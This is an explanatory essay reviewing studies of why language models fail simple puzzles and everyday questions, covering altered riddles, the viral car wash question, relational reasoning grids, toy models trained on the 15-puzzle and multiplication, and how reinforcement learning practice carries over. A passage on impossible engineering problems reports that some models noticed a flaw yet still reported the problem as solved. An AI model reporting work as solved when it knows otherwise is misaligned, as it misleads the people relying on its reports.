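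The English translation of the edited puzzle is ambiguous. It says the cars "travel in the opposite directions", which is also true of two cars approaching each other. The Chinese phrase doesn't have this problem. Yan and colleagues report that o1 fails the English version too, but a careful person might also fail it.

Long reasoning gave no advantage on the edited problems, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 percent with it and 27 percent without it. This seems to conflict with the results for Alice and the unpuzzles, where reasoning models did better. One difference is that 32 of the 158 edited problems have no solution, and several leading models recognised fewer than one in ten of these as unsolvable. A model that has learned from many exercises with answers may use its extra working to look for an answer even when none exists.

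### People and altered riddles

We can't learn much from these results about how models differ from people unless people attempt the same questions. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared models and people on 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve.

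Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9 percent of the real riddles correctly and 50.7 percent of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5 percent correctly, compared with 50.5 percent of the real ones. The models' typical mistake was to invent a trick, such as a horse named Monday.

The altered riddles can fairly be called misleading, because many still ask how something is possible when nothing about it seems impossible, which invites the reader to look for a catch. The scoring allowed for this by accepting any answer that resolved the problem logically. More importantly, people given the same questions looked for a catch in 12 percent of their answers to altered riddles, compared with 50 percent for the models. People still got one in five answers wrong, but they made mistakes less often than the models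 did.

The study also has the most direct evidence of memorization. The experimenters gave each model the first 40 percent of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The model with the best recall reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. When a model could closely reproduce a riddle, it was more likely to solve the real version and less likely to solve the altered one. Difficulty or bad wording would not produce these opposite effects.

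These results are for models answering with their reasoning modes switched off. Even then, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 percent of the 60 questions right, so not every model has this habit. Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that it is sensible to expect a trick if nearly every text written as a riddle has one. They reply that a model relying on the form has still failed to check the content. That is true, but it makes the failure look more like a bad habit than a missing ability.

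Psychologists call a similar habit in people the Einstellung effect. Someone who knows a method that usually works keeps using it when a simpler or different one is needed. Song and colleagues likewise attribute some failures to weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a habitual response. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models for the effect with medical cases in which altered details point away from the familiar diagnosis. Stronger models did better on the ordinary cases, but they still made mistakes on the altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrongly gave the familiar diagnosis at a higher rate (60.9 percent) than some less capable models. Better models know the usual answer more surely, which can make an exception harder to notice.

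The claim that models "only recite" is therefore too strong. o3 scored 80 percent on unpuzzles with a new story, and training on unrelated solutions helped with Alice. Recitation alone can't explain either result. A better explanation is that a familiar question makes its familiar answer more likely, and the model sometimes gives that answer without checking whether the details still fit. The car wash question tests for the same lapse but leaves the deciding fact unstated.

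### Problems with nothing to recite

Language models struggle with some simple-looking tasks even when the questions are new. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), by Lukas Fesser, Ada Fang and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute and elsewhere, generated thousands of new problems that vary in what the paper calls relational complexity, the number of factors a solver must consider together.

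In one set of tasks, a model sees a square grid of numbers with one missing and has to choose the right value from eight options. Under one rule, each number is the previous one plus a fixed amount, so the model has to consider only two things at a time. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved these almost perfectly, and accuracy was still 91 percent on grids with 900 numbers. Under another rule, the last number in each row is the sum of all the others (sometimes with the sign reversed), so the model has to consider more numbers as the rows get longer. On nine-by-nine grids, only GPT-5.2 beat random guessing, with 21 percent against 12.5. The models could handle larger grids under the first rule, so the amount of text wasn't the obstacle.

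John (2026), in *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*, the institute's own account, quotes the senior researcher Marinka Zitnik as saying that models struggle because tasks "require reasoning about many interacting pieces simultaneously". The word "simultaneously" is open to doubt. A solver can add up a row by keeping a running total, holding only two numbers at a time. The paper itself assigns a complexity of only two to checking whether 50 molecules share a formula, because a solver can go through them one by one. The hard part of the grid task may be discovering the rule.

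The biology task also has a simpler explanation, which is that errors accumulate as the list gets longer. Models had to name every species in a family tree that had independently developed the same short sequence, and an answer counted only if the whole list was right. Average accuracy fell from 35 percent with four such species to 1 percent with 25. A model that judged each species correctly 77 percent of the time would get all four right in 35 percent of cases (0.77⁴) and all 25 right in about 0.1 percent. The actual decline is less steep than this, so accumulated errors are enough to explain it.

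Letting the models write up to 16,384 tokens raised accuracy on two of the grid tasks by 2 or 3 points and barely affected chemistry. Current reasoning models can write far more, so a higher limit might still help. John describes some of the tasks as relatively simple for humans, but few people would say that of a grid of 900 numbers, and the paper's main results include no human scores.

### What has been repeated on the newest models

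Nobody appears to have published results for the leading models of late 2026 on the Alice problem, the unpuzzles, RoR-Bench, the altered riddles or the Kempner tasks. The large failures on the Alice problem and RoR-Bench come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and unpuzzle scores were already improving from one model generation to the next.

The closest recent test is *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (October 2026). It pairs sound engineering problems with flawed versions that have no valid solution, similar to the unsolvable items in RoR-Bench. In three runs, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29 and 28. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores because the problems are different, but they suggest that models have become much better at noticing when a question has no answer.

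The models are also still inconsistent. On a set of 25 solvable problems, GPT-6 Sol found the answer at least once in three runs for 24 of them, but in all three runs for only 16, while GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time. Opus 5's apparent lead over the older Opus 4.8 did not hold when the experimenters collected new answers, which is a reason to be cautious about any comparison based on a single run. In some cases a model noticed that a problem was flawed but still reported it as solved, so a wrong final answer to an altered puzzle does not prove that the model overlooked the change.

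## The car wash question: from an anecdote to a controlled measurement

The correct answer to the car wash question depends on what researchers call a hidden constraint, a fact that the person asking takes for granted and doesn't mention. The question comes from the social network Mastodon, where a user named Kévin posted on 15 February 2026 that he had tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity. He reported that all four recommended walking the 50 metres, which would leave the car behind.

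The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). But four answers show only that the mistake can happen, not how often or why.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Four days after the post, Wunderlich published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for Opper, which sells access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose driving. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five chose driving every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 gave both answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

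Ten tries per model are too few to establish Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer isn't accessible to the 33 models that never gave it. A model that answers correctly 10 percent of the time would still fail all ten tries about 35 percent of the time.

Some of the right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar answered that the user should drive on the single try because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

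Opper also had the data company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent said drive. That is close to GPT-5's score and surprisingly low for a question that supposedly anyone can answer. Careless tapping may explain some of the other answers. But if careless people hit each button equally often, 57 percent of participants would have to be careless for that to explain all of them. Many people probably misread the question or read it differently.

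Opper has an interest in the outcome, because the article recommends adding examples and background to prompts, a service the company sells. That is more reason to doubt the advice than to doubt the counts, since Opper has released the data from every run.

### Changing the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the distance and the hidden constraint each contribute to the answer. They used seven models whose weights are public, so that software could read the probability of each possible next word. After the question they inserted the opening of a final answer and compared the two words that could follow:

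s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score is positive when "walk" is more probable than "drive" and negative when it is less probable. Each additional point multiplies the odds of "walk" by about 2.7, so a score of 2.2 means "walk" is nine times as probable as "drive".

They calculated this score at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

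The coffee curve should therefore start above zero and fall as the distance grows. The car wash curve should be flat and below zero, because the car has to be there whether the trip is 10 metres or 10 kilometres. None of the seven models had a flat curve. In each one, the car wash curve fell in nearly the same shape as the coffee curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but it sat lower. Four of the models show the range:

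| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee: drives from | Car wash: drives from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The goal of washing the car pushes every model toward driving. At 10 metres, it lowers Qwen3-32B's preference for walking from 8.4 points to 4.9, so the model still favours walking. The goal acts like one more consideration, which a short enough distance outweighs. But having the car there is a prerequisite for washing it, so no saving of time or fuel makes up for leaving it at home.

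GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six wordings of the car wash question that Li and colleagues tried at 100 metres. Its curve has the same slope as the others but starts lower, because the model has little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. But in Opper's test, it answered correctly in only one of ten runs.

The other six models wrongly favoured walking, with values above zero, until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The slope itself is not a mistake, because a sensible person might be sure about driving 10 metres to a car wash and surer still about driving 10 kilometres.

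The method also doesn't allow a chain of thought, so it measures something like a first impression. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometres, which it probably wouldn't recommend after reasoning through the question. Models don't always ignore constraints, however. When Li and colleagues varied the price of a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service the user needed, five of six models chose the suitable shop at every price.

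### Taking the constraint away

A model can get the car wash question right because it recognises that the car has to be there, or because it favours driving in general. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues change the errand to one that doesn't require the car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash. A model that still recommends driving was probably not reasoning about the car in the original question.

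They built a test called CORE-100 from 100 pairs of everyday questions, each with two possible actions. In the Active version a hidden constraint applies, and in the Removed version a small edit lifts it. One pair differs by a single word, with a lamp in place of a couch that is too heavy to carry. Let p_A be the chance that a model chooses the action the constraint requires in the Active version, and p_R the chance that it chooses the same action in the Removed version, where it is wrong. Selectivity is the difference:

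S = p_A − p_R

A model that always adapts to the constraint scores 1 − 0 = 1. One that always recommends driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always recommends walking scores 0 − 0 = 0. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. Claude chose correctly every time a constraint applied, but in 18 percent of its answers to the Removed questions it acted as if the constraint were still there, which Li and colleagues call over-activation.

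| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models in the test applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one, so a test with only Active questions would overstate their accuracy. GPT-5.4 would score 92 percent on such a test, but its average accuracy over both versions is about 80 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first place to fourth when the Removed questions are included.

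Selectivity treats the two errors as equally bad, but a user might not. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to a car wash to get the car cleaned wastes the whole trip. Someone who wants practical advice might reasonably prefer Opus 4.6 to a more selective model that occasionally misses a constraint. Selectivity is more useful for judging whether a model's answer depends on the constraint at all.

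The human reference score of 0.867 overstates how well people do. Five raters judged each version of a question, and a pair entered the test only if at least four of them agreed on the right action in both versions. Under that rule, the human score could not fall below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, however hard people found the rejected questions. GPT-5.4's score of 0.61 is barely above this minimum. The car wash scenario is not in CORE-100 because it failed the checks with human raters even after a rewrite.

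Automatic graders can make the same kind of mistake as the models. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of answers and gave it a note describing the hidden constraint from the Active version. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. Without the note, it graded all of them correctly.

### Things that have to be there

Models missed presence constraints far more often than any other type. Li and colleagues use this term for cases where some object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. Across the ten models, p_A was 0.73 on the 16 presence questions and between 0.92 and 1.00 on the other types, such as a closed shop or a tool that can't do the job. When a user asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

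A larger but less controlled set of 500 prompts produced the same pattern. On questions where a constraint applied, 14 models averaged 61.5 percent on presence constraints and 82 to 93 percent on the other types.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem is true of some models but not others. On the presence questions in CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were each right 96 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 47 percent of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28 percent. These models are from July 2026 or earlier.

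### Why the distance wins

The usual explanation is salience. The distance is the most prominent detail in the question, and a short distance normally means walking. Later polls on Opper's website fit this well. In *I want to wash my car*, 37 of 50 models recommended walking 50 metres. In another poll, where a user changed the distance to 8,500 metres, 44 of 46 recommended driving. The car has to be at the car wash in both cases, so most of the models that recommended driving for the longer trip probably did so because of the distance.

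Li and colleagues also found that accuracy rose from 70 to 84 percent as they made the misleading detail weaker. This is poorer evidence than it looks, because the weak version of their car wash prompt puts the car wash two miles away. Many people would drive that far for any errand, so a model could answer correctly without considering that the car has to be there.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tested the effect of salience on 12 models with 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that suggest a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8 percent of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30 percent. The models did worse on requests that contained a larger quantity of irrelevant numbers.

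Models often pointed out the problem but complied anyway. GLM-5.1 mentioned the impossibility and declined in 27 percent of cases, but in 44 percent it mentioned the impossibility and still supplied the plan. When the experimenters asked about the same facts without the surrounding task, models that had complied in this way could often state the facts correctly, so in those cases, at least, they had the knowledge and didn't apply it.

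The failure rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the team kept requests that a test model failed and rewrote the ones it passed to hide the problem better. Li and colleagues' objection to other tests also applies to this study. Every request contains a trap, so the scores can't show whether the models that avoid more traps also object to more sound requests.

Another possible explanation is a lack of reasoning time. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, IBM scientist Chris Hay attributes the failures to smaller models and to models with their "thinking" mode switched off. Wunderlich's results support this only in part. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time. A model can just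 as easily use the extra reasoning to compare travel times.

### Prompts that help, and then don't

Jo, an independent researcher, took up the question after InterviewMate, an application that coaches people during job interviews, answered "drive" when other systems answered "walk". Jo wanted to know which part of InterviewMate's instructions was responsible. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a distance of 100 metres, Jo ran 20 trials for each set of instructions.

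| Instructions | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Expert role | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Role and reasoning template | 17 |
| Role, template and facts | 19 |
| All of these and retrieved background | 20 |

The template, STAR, is a standard way to prepare interview answers. It requires the model to write the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Jo found that the answer depended on the wording of the task line. In all 17 successes, that line was about getting the car to the car wash, and in all three failures it was about the person getting there. Once the text contains a line about moving the car, "drive" becomes a much more probable continuation.

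The template adds no information about cars, so its success shows that Sonnet 4.5 already had the knowledge it needed. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that scored zero out of ten in Wunderlich's test, which is another reason to doubt that the correct answer was inaccessible to all 33. Without the template, the model also corrected itself in 19 of 20 trials when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, although that question contains most of the answer.

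In a second experiment, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, published in March 2026, Jo put the same template inside InterviewMate's real instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines, and used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short original instructions, the model was right in all 100 trials of a follow-up check. With the long instructions, it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Accuracy clearly fell with the long prompt, but the perfect score with the short one may be due more to the newer model than to the template, because Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the template.

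Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its answer before it has reasoned. In a separate trial, the model began one reply with "Short answer: Walk", went through the template, worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Most replies in the main experiment never reached that constraint, which came up in 0 of 20 trials with the first profile and 7 of 20 with the second. The early answer may have influenced the rest of the reply, or the limit of 30 to 60 words for most answers may have left too little room for reasoning. The long prompt changed too many things at once to tell.

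Jo also never tried the template on a question where walking was right. Li and colleagues made that check with three prompts of their own on four models. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions the goal required, or break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, a small one of 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 with the goal breakdown. Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions hardly changed its Active answers and made it apply absent constraints about 5 percentage points more often.

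Some models had little room to improve on Active questions, but GPT-5.4 had more. Its errors there were all on presence questions, which it got wrong more than half the time, and none of the three prompts raised its overall Active accuracy by more than half a percentage point. This seems to contradict Jo's first experiment, but the answer format may explain the difference. Li and colleagues required the choice on the first line of the reply, so unless a model reasoned separately beforehand, it had to answer before it could list anything. Jo suspects the same ordering in InterviewMate's long prompt.

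### Whether the question is fair

Many people who saw the viral post blamed the question, since the user might be washing the car at home and need supplies, or the car might already be at the car wash. People also normally ask whether to walk or drive only when both are possible, so a cooperative listener might look for a reading in which walking makes sense. The 28.5 percent of people who said "walk" may include some who did this. The scenario also failed the human checks for CORE-100, another sign that it is less clear than it seems.

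Most of the models' replies don't fit this defence. Jo sorted the wrong answers and found that about 70 percent argued only from the distance and another 20 percent added points about fuel or the environment. The remaining 10 percent acknowledged that the car had to be there and still recommended walking. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but Jo also tested the defence more directly. One set of instructions said that the car was parked in the user's driveway, which rules out the reading in which it is already at the car wash, and the model still got 14 of 20 answers wrong.

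A model can also answer well when a question is ambiguous. Hay says that constant requests for clarification "would get annoying really quickly", but a good answer can cover the other readings without them. In an exchange on Opper's website, GPT-5.5 recommended driving and added that walking would do if the user only wanted to pay in advance or pick up supplies.

The original question is therefore a poor way to measure how often models miss hidden constraints, since people disagree about the answer too. The presence questions in CORE-100 are much better because human raters agreed on the answers, and several models still failed them.

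### Newer models and the effect of publicity

The most recent answers in Opper's polls are from about July 2026. In *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all recommended driving because the car had to be there. That is encouraging, but each model answered only once, and six of the eleven models that passed Wunderlich's single try failed at least one of the next ten. Newer versions have not always done better, either. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, but its successor, Opus 4.7, recommended walking in the exchange with GPT-5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 probably get the question right, but there don't seem to be any repeated tests showing how reliably they do so.

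They may also have seen the answer. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says the example no longer works because it is on Reddit and has "been learned". Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question", which suggests it recognized the question. But Opper also has a reply in which Opus 4.6 calls it a "classic lateral-thinking question". That model was already answering perfectly four days after the Mastodon post, far too soon for the post to have been in its training data. So a model can evidently recognize this type of puzzle without having seen this one.

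Access to the discussion doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In a poll of six models on Opper's website, Sonar Pro, which can search the web, cited search results about a car wash 100 metres away and recommended walking because 50 metres was even shorter.

The gift card version would be more informative about how much publicity has helped the newest models than the original question, which can't settle this. A model that had only learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash is nearby would get the gift card version wrong.

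## Small models trained from scratch, and what their training covers

Researchers who train a small model on one task, using examples they made themselves, know what was in its training data. When the model fails, they can count the similar examples in that data, change the examples or the training method, and train it again.

### A model that solves hard boards and fails easy ones

The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model to play the puzzle.

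The model's vocabulary has 17 tokens: the fifteen tiles, the empty square and a full stop that means "solved". Each training text begins with 16 tokens describing a starting board, then lists the tile that moves at each step, and ends with the full stop. Bhatia made a million random boards and had an ordinary program, the "teacher", solve each one. The model learned only by predicting the next token in these texts.

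On 3,000 new random boards, the model played the same moves as the teacher on 2,996. It solved two of the other four with different moves and failed the remaining two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has about 10.5 trillion solvable boards and the training set contained one in ten million of them.

Then Bhatia tried a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also lost on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. Its first wrong moves had probabilities above 97 percent, so retrying would help little. Ten attempts at temperature 1 would have at most a 26 percent chance of producing the right first token at least once.

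Most random boards are at least 30 moves from the solution. Only about 3.4 million boards, or one in three million, are within 20 moves, so there is a roughly 70 percent chance that a million random boards include none of them. Just two boards are one move away, because the solved board has its empty square in a corner, next to two tiles. The chance that either was among the training set's starting boards is about one in five million. Easy boards are therefore out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples common in the training data.

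Every solution passes through a nearly solved position just before it ends, so such positions appeared about a million times in the model's training data. The model also made the last move correctly in almost all its tests. But none of its training texts started from a nearly solved position. The model may have learned to treat the beginning of any text as the beginning of a long solution, whatever the board looks like.

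Rarity alone doesn't explain the failure either. Bhatia reports that the model can solve the hardest puzzles, which are also rare, with only 17 boards needing the maximum of 80 moves. The moves it learned for average boards probably still work on very hard ones, because both look equally scrambled. If this explanation is right, adding enough nearly solved starting boards to the training set should remove the failure.

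### Plenty of examples, and still no multiplication

A model can also fail on problems just like those it trained on. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers and tested it on 1,000 others. It got about 1 percent right.

The model had to write the answer immediately, starting with the units digit. For each digit it needs a running sum. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃. The running sum for digit k of the answer is

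running sum = (all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from the previous digit

The thousands digit of 8331 × 5015 comes from 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 = 48, plus a carry of 1. The total is 49, so 9 goes into the answer and 4 is carried to the next digit. The carry of 1 depends on six earlier products, whereas the units digit needs only 1×5.

The model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four in between. About 81 percent of its digits were right. If the errors had been independent, about 19 percent of its eight-digit answers would have been entirely correct, but only about 1 percent were, because nearly every answer had an error in the middle digits. Training for longer did not help, and neither did using twelve layers instead of two.

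A model of the same size and design reached 100 percent when trained with a method called implicit chain of thought. Its training examples at first included the intermediate steps in writing. Bai and colleagues then removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. By the end, the model did the steps internally.

To find out how the successful model multiplies, Bai and colleagues examined its attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The model's first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at various positions in the text. When the model writes an answer digit, its second layer reads from the positions that hold the products needed for that digit. The researchers could also estimate the running sum far more accurately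 from the successful model's internal numbers than from the failed model's.

This suggested a simpler fix. They went back to ordinary training without any written working, but added a second objective of predicting the running sum, such as the 49 above, at each answer digit. The same two-layer model then got 99 percent of the problems right.

So the small model was capable of multiplication, but ordinary training didn't find the method. Bai and colleagues think training got stuck in a local optimum, a state that small adjustments don't improve even though a much better solution exists. The architecture can't explain the failure, since the models that failed and the models that succeeded had the same one. *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago news article about the study, is therefore wrong to attribute the failure to the lack of an architecture that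 can store and retrieve intermediate results.

The experiment doesn't support the article's further claim that even the most advanced systems can't do four-digit multiplication. A commercial model can write out the partial products or use a calculator, and Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) that reached 95 percent accuracy after training on the task.

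*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that multiplication is difficult because writing the numbers in a single line puts digits that belong together far apart. When the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby information, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is a good reason not to call multiplication inherently hard for neural networks, but it is less help to a language model, which normally receives its numbers as a line of text.

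The training set for the 15-puzzle lacked a type of starting board. The one for multiplication had plenty of suitable problems, but the training gave the model too little guidance toward the intermediate steps. More examples of the same kind would probably not have helped, so a simple mistake may not come from a gap in the data.

### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Several researchers have proposed that uneven training also explains the simple mistakes of large models. These models first learn to predict text from much of the internet (pre-training). Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring is easiest to automate when a program can check the result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running code.

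In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy argues that an AI's improvement at a task depends mostly on how far it can "practice" the task. It must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get a score for each. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions well, so models should improve fastest there, while their performance elsewhere depends on what carries over from that practice.

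The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports a contrast Karpathy drew in April 2026 between OpenAI's free voice mode, which fumbles silly questions from Instagram videos, and its most expensive coding model, which can spend an hour coherently restructuring a large program. But these are different products, and Karpathy suspects that OpenAI has neglected the voice mode. The difference may come more from one model being older than from what each was trained to do.

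In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, offered a related explanation for why models can do so well on hard tests and yet, for instance, keep swapping one bug for another. He suggested that companies, perhaps without meaning to, design their reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the tests on which they want good scores. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours.

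The second part of Sutskever's explanation is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The explanation needs both parts, because if programming skills carried over fully to everyday questions, it wouldn't matter that companies train models on one and neglect the other. He offered this as a possible explanation and said he wasn't sure.

Everyday questions can have checkable answers too. "Drive" is as easy to check as the answer to an equation, and so is the number of mugs without steam. A lack of checkable answers may explain why models improve more slowly at writing essays or giving advice, but their slower progress on these short questions is more plausibly due to developers having had little incentive to produce thousands of them. Karpathy has since added a similar economic reason, which is that companies favour training tasks that bring in revenue.

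Training is also starting to cover subjects that lack reliable checking programs. *RLPR* (2025) describes a method that uses the probability the model gives to a reference answer as the score.

### How far practice carries over

The proposal depends on how much training in one area improves a model in others. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of the same small, four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking its answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, with its replies scored by a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which replies people prefer.

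| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Mathematics practice raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but less than half as much as practising conversation did. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, didn't close that gap and scored only 30.3 on conversation.

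This supports a moderate version of the proposal, in which training helps most on the tasks it covers and somewhat on others. It doesn't fit a strict version, in which training helps only on the tasks it covers. The conversation scores measure how often another model preferred the replies, not common sense, so a model could score well with pleasant, thorough replies even if it told someone to walk to the car wash.

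In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on hard questions helps models answer easy ones. They used the results of thousands of models to sort the questions in each of six standard tests into ten levels of difficulty, then trained seven models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels, and it sometimes made a model worse on levels far from the one it was trained on. This is closer to the 15-puzzle result, and it comes from models that had ordinary pre-training.

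However, "easy" here means easy for models. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty levels with human measures, such as school grade, and found little or no correlation in most cases. The experiment therefore shows that training at one level may not help at another, but it provides little evidence about questions that people find easy.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a milder result with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of each token. Some models trained only on grade-school problems and others only on very hard mathematics. Both groups improved substantially, and their average scores were within two points of each other, though generally below those of models trained on a mixture. An average could still hide failures on particular easy questions.

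### What the 15-puzzle can't show about large models

Bhatia could count the easy boards in the training data. Even someone with full access to a company's data would struggle to count the examples relevant to questions about car washes, because it isn't clear which texts are relevant. A text about towing a car to a garage might help, and so might one about taking a dog to the vet. Sutskever similarly said in the interview that when a model makes a mistake, it is hard to know whether the pre-training data happened to give that case too little support.

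Without such a count, the explanation can become circular, because someone can say that any question a model fails was out of distribution and that any question it answers correctly must have been covered in training. The altered riddles and the unpuzzles avoid some of this problem because the experimenters knew in advance which version was famous.

The internet also has many counting exercises, children's riddles and descriptions of everyday errands, whereas Bhatia's training set probably had no easy starting boards. If large models have a comparable gap, it must be narrower. Perhaps people seldom write down facts as obvious as the need to bring a car to a car wash, so models have few examples of someone using them to make a decision. This is plausible, but the toy model provides no evidence for it.

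The failures also look different. Bhatia's model was almost certain of its wrong moves, whereas the top five models on Humanity's First Exam solved every family of questions at least once. Thin training coverage might cause occasional errors rather than the constant ones caused by a complete gap, but the 15-puzzle experiment tested only a nearly complete gap.

A more direct test would adapt the method of Yin and colleagues. Researchers could train copies of one model with and without practice on everyday questions that contain hidden constraints, then test them on new questions of the same type and on versions with the constraint removed. If only the copies with practice improved, and they didn't start applying constraints that weren't there, that would be good evidence that lack of practice causes at least some of these mistakes.

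## What theory says a transformer can count, track and compute

Training can't teach a model a task that its design rules out. Nearly all current language models use the transformer design, and researchers have proved several limits on what a transformer can compute. Writers often cite these limits to explain simple mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

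In 2024 many chatbots answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. Most developers build their models' vocabularies with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large sample of text. Frequent strings therefore become single tokens. GPT-4o's vocabulary splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). The model receives only a number for each piece, so to count the r's it must already know that "raw" contains one and "berry" two, and then add them.

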